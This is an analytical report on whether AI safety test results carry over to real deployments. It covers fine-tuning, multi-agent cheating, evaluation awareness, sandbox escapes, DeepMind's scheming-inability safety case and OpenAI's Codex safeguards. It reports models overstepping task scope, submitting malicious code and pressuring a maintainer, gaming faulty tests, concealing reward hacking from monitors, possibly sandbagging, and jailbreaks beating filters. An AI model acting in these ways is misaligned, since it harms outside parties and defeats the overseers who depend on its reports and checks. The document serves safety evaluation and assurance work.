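An accident allowed a more direct comparison of a model's words and actions. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which UK AISI had deliberately left on, and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and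 used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation, observed what the model did, and asked it about the scope of its task. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It would therefore have scored well on a questionnaire about those situations. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

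Questionnaires can still support narrower claims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young do not object to using one to test how well a model predicts people's moral judgements, which is how they describe the ETHICS benchmark. But if the result is called something like "safety" or "trust", readers may wrongly apply it to agents, even if the test's developers never did.

Preference training has a similar gap, since it usually compares two short texts written in reply to one short prompt. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, standard preference training made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. The model could accurately be called "trained on human preferences" and "aligned in conversation", but neither description was good evidence of how it would behave as an agent.

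### From a tested model to a fine-tuned one

Companies often fine-tune a model that somebody else has tested, which means they train it further on their own examples. The product may keep the original model's name and reputation, but the tests were done before the extra training.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can make chat models refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they trained two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested each model on 330 harmful requests before and after the training. The share of requests that drew clearly harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They suggested that the models had partly forgotten their safety training,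 or that learning to be more helpful had worked against learning to refuse.

Both models are long out of date, and the result concerns only refusals. Betley and colleagues studied something closer to unintended aims in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should rule over humans. The original model gave none. The fine-tuned model still refused most harmful requests, so a company that reran only its refusal tests would have missed most of the change.

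The same flawed code did not have this effect when the people in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. A company that checked only the code therefore could not have told which of the two training sets was dangerous.

Further training can also make a fault harder to detect. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model using a monitor that read its written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept reward hacking but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment also arises when training penalises only the final actions, and that the concealed reward hacking generalises to unseen tasks. After such training, a clean report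 from the monitor is weaker evidence than before.

Fine-tuning does not necessarily do damage. A company can check by rerunning the tests on the model it intends to use, and 330 requests is not many. But it needs to do this for each property it wants to claim the model has.

### From one agent to many

Developers usually test agents one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in teams that read and build on each other's work. Vaid studied how working in such teams affects rule-following, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault.

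When agents running the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, each piece marked accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4% among those that saw only honest work.

Ten comparisons, covering 1,779 agents, gave a combined odds ratio of 119 (95% interval 72 to 197). If an event has probability p, its odds are

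p / (1 − p)

A 7% chance of cheating is odds of about 0.075. Multiplying those odds by 119 gives about 9, which is a probability of 90%.

Teammates explained only part of the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated (133 of 408). Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%), while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68. So the 7% rate for the model working alone also depended on what its instructions said about grading.

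Vaid offers two explanations for the effect of a teammate's cheat. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the cheat may simply show agents a method that works. If the second is right, agents working alone may have obeyed the rule partly because they hadn't found a way to break it, and the 7% figure made them look better aligned than they were. The evidence partly supports both explanations. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. When an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

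The models differed a great deal. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so its true cheating rate under these conditions is probably below about 3.5%. Its good behaviour seems to carry over from one agent to a team. Vaid warns that how the models rank may depend on the setting. In another 2026 study, Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied reward hacks from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

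In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated every round. The share of cheats reached 30% within a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

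A smaller experiment is slightly at odds with that last result. In it, 70% of the agents shown an accepted cheat on one problem also cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference seems to depend on what remains in the agent's context. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Agents have also cited each other's example in at least one case outside these experiments. Lu and Bengio recount that roughly 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in 2026. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

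### From the test to ordinary use

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from it as low. Part of the evidence concerned sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model in the UK AISI incident.

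This does not mean that Mythos 5.2 stays inside the sandbox 97% of the time. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which models get routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something helpful left outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. Reaching outside and misusing what is there are separate behaviours, so a model can have a low rate of one and a much higher rate of the other.

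A larger problem is that the model may have known it was being tested. In UK AISI's own testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). How much this matters depends on whether suspicion changes what the model does:

P(violation) = P(suspects) × P(violation | suspects) + P(does not) × P(violation | does not)

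The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, but suppose they came from the same one. If suspecting a test made no difference, the model would break the rules in 3.1% of cases whether it suspected one or not. If it never broke the rules when it suspected a test, all the violations would fall in the other 4% of cases, where it would break the rules 78% of the time (0.031/0.04). The overall score would be 3.1% in both situations.

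Anthropic also measured awareness using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means awareness of a test appears to be connected to a concrete choice the model makes. This is a stricter standard than merely considering the possibility of a test, which may be why the figure is lower than 96%. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

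*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened by saying the environment was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers only one environment, and the line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave. Still, a fivefold difference is large enough that Anthropic should look for it in its own tests.

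A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in ordinary use, because it believes nobody real will get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A model might use the same bad reasoning in ordinary use, which would be worse because the people would be real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

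After assessing several incidents in cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic concluded that the misaligned behaviour was unlikely to arise where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That is plausible for attacks of that kind, although the cancelled gym booking shows that agents sometimes overstep in ordinary use too. But if unusual test conditions, such as a deliberately weakened sandbox, make bad results less relevant to ordinary use, they also make good results less relevant.

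The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment remains low, but describes Anthropic's risk ratings in general as "a function of vibes". The rating may well be right, but the drop from 39% to 3.1% is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because Anthropic has not shown how much of the drop would remain if the model did not suspect a test.

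### Whether safety belongs to the model or the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, argues that safety is a property of the whole system and not of its parts. Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because components can interact in harmful ways. Kroll, Smart and colleagues apply this argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). They treat a model's "safety" or "alignment" scores as facts about a component, which are necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. By "system" they mean the people and organisations involved as well as the software.

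In their aviation example, evidence about one system was also applied to another. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

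Good behavior from a component can be necessary for a safe product without being sufficient. If a developer found before release that its new model often deceived users about what it had done, that alone would be reason enough to stop the release. If the model passed a test for this kind of deception, the developer would still not know whether the finished product was safe for any particular use.

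Lu and Bengio agree that safety needs system-level controls, but they don't treat the system as having one fixed boundary. Assurance may cover a model alone or an agent with its scaffold and guardrails, and an assured agent can then become a component of a larger system. They also sort failures by level. At the gym, the model cancelled a stranger's booking, and the booking system allowed the cancellation. Correcting either fault would have saved the stranger's place, but an investigator who looked only at the whole system would have trouble identifying what to correct.

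Evidence from Anthropic's models suggests that behaviour depends on both the model and how it is deployed. In a set of external cybersecurity exercises, Claude models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them to real organisations' systems. An older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The choice of model therefore mattered even after the surrounding system had failed. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple changes at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%, without any change to the models themselves.

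Component results are therefore useful, but they have to be combined carefully. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action in 3% of tasks, and a monitor misses 10% of forbidden actions in its own tests. If the monitor's misses are independent of what this model does, 0.3% of tasks end with a forbidden action that nobody stops. But if this model mainly attempts the kinds of action that the monitor tends to miss, the figure could be close to 3%. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations have often multiplied small failure probabilities in this way and then ignored the result.

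The model and its monitor may not fail independently. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, so the reasoning that leads a model into a bad action might also help that action get past the monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they anticipated.

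It is sometimes easy to justify applying test results from one model to another. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so a tendency found in one is good evidence about the other wherever their safeguards don't come into play. But Fable blocks many requests about cybersecurity and biology, and as Pogorelec explains, Anthropic then answers them with Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. For those requests, the relevant test results are the ones for the older model that answers.

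## Google DeepMind's safety case for one kind of misbehaviour

Engineers use a safety case to argue from test results that a system is safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them.

In a safety case, a top-level claim rests on more specific claims, and these rest on evidence such as test results. Each step comes with an argument, so a reader who disagrees with the conclusion can find the step they dispute.

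In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It only has to show that the model could not do severe damage if its aims were bad, which is much easier than showing that its aims are good.

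### How the argument works

Phuong and colleagues considered three ways a scheming model might cause severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and sabotaging people's decisions. They argued that all of these would take two abilities. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight unnoticed. The argument then runs:

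1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Phuong and colleagues supported the stealth part of the first premise by comparing AI with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need the same exceptional skill. They cited expert consensus for the situational awareness part.

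For the second premise, Google DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In a stealth test, the model must achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of the awareness tests, in which the model must write something longer than its settings allow. It can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes the settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the awareness tests and on the stealth tests that tested concealment most directly.

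The second premise holds if the model lacks either ability, which makes it more robust if the stealth tests and the awareness tests err independently. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of having missed a real ability. If those errors are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 1%. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could fail both sets for the same reason, and the chance might then be close to 10%. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out.

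### The scope of the top-level claim

Six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the group. DeepMind played a small part in the review. Mary Phuong clarified the top-level claim beforehand, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft.

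The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases in which every claim, argument and piece of evidence must be explicit. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or a step, and the case is complete only when no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's two inventors, worked on the review, so the review is not an independent test of the method.

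The reviewers praised the case's clear structure, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to release those tests. They found the case unusually explicit about possible objections to its argument, and considered its gaps typical of the field. They judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. A research paper could reasonably leave out some of what they found missing.

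Their most important finding about scope was that the top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is much broader than the argument, which covers only scheming. Misaligned models can also do harm openly, as the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking did on a small scale. One of the two papers that Phuong and colleagues cited to support the need for situational awareness also discusses failures that do not require it, such as reward hacking.

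The broad wording was apparently deliberate. As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the claim depends heavily on the oversight. The case contains almost no evidence about the oversight, because all sixteen tests measure what the model can do.

Phuong and colleagues also did not define "severe harm". In a separate paper, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers objected that nobody can check a claim about an undefined property. They defined severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

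It was also unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included the scaffold, memory, tools and filters around it. The reviewers sketched a deployed system with eleven components, including a memory store, access controls, monitors and human reviewers, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only the language model. That conclusion is slightly harsh, because the awareness tests ran the model as an agent that could read and change files. But most of those tests lasted a single session. An agent that keeps notes between sessions, or receives documents about the company it works in, may have more situational awareness than the tests would reveal.

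Phuong and colleagues wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment". That could mean use by a few teams at DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including the people who maintain Android, Chrome and Search. Sabotage could do far more damage if the whole company used the model. The reviewers found no description of which teams would use it, for what purposes, or under what oversight.

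The period the safety case covered was nearly as vague. Phuong and colleagues expected the case to hold in the near future and informally extended it to immediate successors within four months, but they gave no measurable condition under which it would expire. The reviewers considered this a fundamental problem because some of the skills behind stealth and situational awareness, such as planning and understanding what other people believe, also make a model more useful. DeepMind was therefore working to improve some of the same abilities whose absence the case relied on.

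Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI safety cases mostly justify a release at the moment it happens. In aerospace, they point out, a safety case also covers engineers' design decisions and is kept up to date until the system is retired.

### Two accidents and a premise about oversight

The comparison with employees depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for it, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of argument and offered two accidents as counterexamples to the premise.

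On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were about $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, people with ordinary access made a change that ordinary controls failed to stop, and doing so required no skill at concealment.

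The CrowdStrike incident refutes the premise as written. Knight Capital's does not, because the company lost less than half the $1 billion in the reviewers' definition of severe harm. Both are weaker evidence against the claim the argument needs, that people who *want* to cause severe harm usually fail unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. Large companies make a great many changes, and an occasional disaster does not show that an employee could cause one at will.

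The French bank Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is a better counterexample. In 2008 it discovered that a trader had hidden unauthorised bets, and it lost about €4.9 billion. Phuong and colleagues could reply that this trader *was* exceptionally good at concealment. They never defined "top human-level" stealth precisely, so it is hard to say whether they would be right.

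The accidents still make the threshold doubtful. If disastrous changes sometimes get through when nobody is hiding anything, a model might get one through with much less stealth than the best humans have. Showing that it is less stealthy than they are would then not be enough.

The comparison also assumes that companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees, and that agents resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. Phuong and colleagues themselves listed reasons to doubt this, for example that agents can work much faster than people and that companies may save money by supervising them less.

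### What the tests support

To weigh the tests, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(results | claim true) / P(results | claim false)

They published verbal grades instead of numbers because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. An invented example shows how the same results can support one claim much better than another. One narrow claim is that the model cannot reliably do what the awareness tests require. The model might have a 95% chance of failing the tests if this claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Failure would then be 4.75 times as likely if the claim is true, so seeing the model fail would raise a belief of 50% in the claim to about 83%.

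The broad claim is that the model lacks the situational awareness that would matter in deployment. If this is true, the model is again 95% likely to fail. But if it is false, the model might still fail because it gives up too easily or uses the tools badly. If the probability of failure in that case is 60%, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, and a 50% belief in the claim rises to 61%.

For both stealth and situational awareness, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably do what the tests measure, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment.

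Repetition also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two supported the case well and two pointed weakly against it. One of the latter measured whether models could sway people's decisions undetected, which they did 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers considered this more a test of persuasion than of stealth.

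### How DeepMind has used the argument

DeepMind has been cautious in describing this approach. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called the part of its safety framework based on these abilities "exploratory". Two months later, in its report on the newer model Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used the word again and said that it did not yet tie the tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. (The report mentions five stealth tests in one place and four in another.)

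The same report nevertheless relies on the argument. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. DeepMind agreed that this might affect users in rare situations, but judged it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

DeepMind had rerun the tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, so the evidence about abilities was reasonably fresh. But the premise about oversight was carried over from Phuong and colleagues, who had argued it for use inside Google, whereas outside companies use Gemini 3 Pro under whatever oversight they have. The judgement may well be right, since few customers could cause a billion-dollar disaster even if they tried, but it needs a further argument for why reasoning about use inside Google also applies to outside companies.

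The tests have since gained a more formal role, and failing them now counts directly towards a model's release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the external review, sets a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Tracked levels cover significant risks that may arise below the thresholds for severe ones. Under the framework, DeepMind deems a model acceptable to deploy if it reaches none of the tracked or critical levels, on the grounds that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to such harm.

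The framework also partly addresses the problem of expiry. DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model before external release if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. If a model reaches a tracked level, DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and at the higher, critical levels it adds a safety case.

### A robotics company tries to reuse the case

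*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explores what would happen if a customer tried to reuse DeepMind's case. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers at an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The company's rules require a very low risk of injury and losses below $10 million from faults in the agent's code.

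The team hoped to reuse DeepMind's case unchanged as part of its own, but the case assumed deployment inside Google. RobotCorp would get the model without Google's reviewers, monitoring and access controls, and the argument about stealth depends on such oversight. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's inability case is arguably a control case, meaning an argument that safeguards around a model would stop it from doing harm. Boeing made a similar mistake when it cited a subsystem's record in a military tanker as evidence about the 737 MAX.

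The harm threshold didn't fit either. A $50 million loss would be five times RobotCorp's limit but far below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. A robot killing one factory worker would also fall short of the reviewers' definition. DeepMind didn't set the $1 billion figure, but no sensible reading of "significantly harm humanity" would include a single factory accident. All the unanswered objections to the original argument would also have applied to RobotCorp's use of it.

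The team ended up writing its own claim:

| Part of the claim | DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and version | "AI model X", with or without tools, memory and filters | A named model version, scaffold and set of permissions |
| Property | Could not cause severe harm, left undefined | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty |
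| Conditions | Internal deployment at Google, not delimited | Use by the product development team, with checks on code and physical limits on robots |
| Evidence | Sixteen tests of the model's abilities | Mostly still to be gathered |
| Period | The near future | Three months, with new checks after any change to the configuration |

RobotCorp's claim is far easier to check, but a reader who saw only "over the next 3 months" could easily misread it. The three months limit how long the agent may write code under the claim, while the claim covers any harm over the whole life of the robots that run that code.

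The team divided the allowance of 1 in 10,000 among three causes: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. In the draft, the whole scheming allowance then goes to harm through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm that a scheming agent might do directly to the company's systems. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this last division is unfinished and that the 1 in 10,000 has no derivation.

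Nobody could establish a figure like 1 in 40,000 by using the agent and waiting. To be 95% confident that an event has a probability below p, one needs about 3/p trials in which it never happens, which here means about 120,000 three-month deployments.

Layers of safeguards make the target more realistic. Suppose the agent attempts one dangerous change every three months, the code checks miss 1 in 200 such changes, and the robot's physical limits fail to contain 1 in 200 of those. Harm would then occur in 1 in 40,000 three-month periods, and about 600 successful trials would be enough to test each safeguard. This works only if the physical limits are no more likely to fail on changes the checks miss than on those they catch. RobotCorp also needs independence within each layer, so its plan calls for evidence that its code-checking tools do not all miss the same faults.

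Since most of the evidence didn't exist, the team also stopped asking the company to approve the agent for use. Instead, it asked the company to decide only whether to pay for developing and testing the safeguards. Deployment would be a separate decision later.

The exercise shows in detail which parts of a developer's safety case a customer would have to replace. It doesn't show that the proposed safeguards would work, because RobotCorp is fictional. Nor does it independently confirm the external review, since two of the people behind the study had worked on that review.

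### Component safety cases

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply component safety cases to integrators, the companies that build a model into their own products. Safety depends on the whole product and its surroundings, so the component case covers only the supplier's part, and the integrator has to make the safety case for the rest.

Other industries already do this. The supplier of an electronic part may not know which car it will end up in. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, the supplier can state the assumptions its safety claim depends on, and the carmaker has to check that they hold. Railway engineers call such statements safety application conditions, which specify how a component must be used for the claim to hold and what the integrator must do.

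For a coding agent, one condition might be that the agent cannot add its own code to the finished product without approval. The integrator might have to enforce this through access controls and repeat certain tests after giving the agent a new tool. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to describe the known ways their models fail, and to state which configuration their test results apply to, so customers can tell when a change has made the results out of date.

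An inability case that didn't depend on oversight would suit customers best, because it would hold wherever they used the model. Barrett and colleagues doubt that such arguments will still be possible for the most capable models. They cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a sign of how far stealth and situational awareness have already developed. A case showing that the model is aligned would be just as convenient, but Barrett and colleagues know of none.

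That leaves safety cases whose conclusions depend on safeguards the customer has to provide. These mean more work for integrators, some of whom will not meet the conditions, but they would at least know what the conditions are. If Phuong and colleagues had listed the oversight they were assuming, RobotCorp's team could have compared the list with its own arrangements on the first day.

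## OpenAI's safeguards: misuse, misalignment and unreleased models

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code as an agent and the first whose hacking ability led the company to apply extra protections. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Most of the safeguards in the card are meant to stop customers from misusing the model, but a reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had activated every safeguard its rules require for that level of hacking ability. A watchdog group soon claimed that those rules also required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had left them out.

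In July, experimental OpenAI agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. California is now suing OpenAI, partly over its public statements about its safeguards for such tests.

### What OpenAI tested

The system card begins with conversational tests. OpenAI chose cases that its earlier models had handled badly and checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex produced anything its policies forbid. The model did about as well as GPT-5.2-Thinking. But OpenAI says it doesn't believe these tests reflect real-world risk for a model built for coding, and that it published the results partly for consistency with its other system cards. Citing the scores as evidence that the coding agent is safe means ignoring that warning.

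OpenAI calls a model's cybersecurity capability "High" if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In the most realistic test, which involves breaking into simulated networks, it passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. One success in 16 attempts was enough to pass a scenario.

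OpenAI considers these passes necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lack the defences of a well-protected target. It therefore concluded only that it could not rule out High capability, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was less careful and called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The exaggeration probably did little harm, since anyone who believed it would only have been more cautious.

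### Safeguards against malicious customers

OpenAI describes four main safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests. A monitor checks prompts, actions and answers, and can block dangerous ones. OpenAI also tracks risky accounts and can ban them. Customers who often use the riskiest functions must verify their identity.

OpenAI gives detailed evidence about these safeguards, including evidence of their weaknesses. In a deliberately difficult test, the monitor caught about 78% of the prompts and 89% of the answers it should have flagged. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that would get harmful answers to all six sample requests, and found six such jailbreaks. They tested earlier models, but OpenAI thinks this probably made little difference. UK AISI took about ten hours to find a jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of the requests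 in a test set, with up to 200 tries at each.

The number of tries is an important condition. If every try had the same probability p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.778

and p would be about 0.75%. Some requests are probably much easier than others, so the true rates will vary, but a reader who saw only "78%" might think that the jailbreak usually works the first time.

These results are evidence about malicious customers. They say much less about a misaligned model working inside OpenAI:

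| Safeguard | Effect on a malicious customer | Effect on a misaligned agent inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines to help with an attack | Uncertain, because nobody has asked for an attack |
| Monitor | Blocks harmful requests and answers | Could catch the agent's own attacks, if OpenAI runs it on internal work |
| Account tracking | Leads to warnings or a ban | Little, because no customer is at fault |
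| Identity checks | Keep untrustworthy people away from the riskiest functions | Little, because OpenAI's staff already have access |

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that refusals and monitoring aimed at malicious users can also limit what a misaligned model is able to do. That is plausible for monitoring, but to rely on it OpenAI would have to show that the monitor runs when the model is used inside the company and recognises attacks that no user requested.

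OpenAI also took some precautions against the model's own mistakes. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to undo changes that a user makes while the model is working, and the product runs by default in a sandbox without network access. These measures mostly protect customers' files and computers.

### The rule about misalignment

The Preparedness Framework has different rules for releasing a highly capable hacking model and for using it inside the company. Before external deployment, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse. For "large-scale internal deployment", the framework requires safeguards against misalignment that meet OpenAI's High standard, and refers to Appendix C.2.

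The same row of the framework describes two risks. The first is that attackers could automate hacking and do more of it. The second is that models could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes or monitoring, after which OpenAI might no longer be able to track or reduce any of the other risks. The framework ties this second risk to models that have the capability "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

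The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had already responded to this objection in a note late in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability comes with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed.

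The rule applies to use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to customers did not trigger it, although the release started the argument. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", but OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its Codex agents through its standard software, which suggests many of its staff used them.

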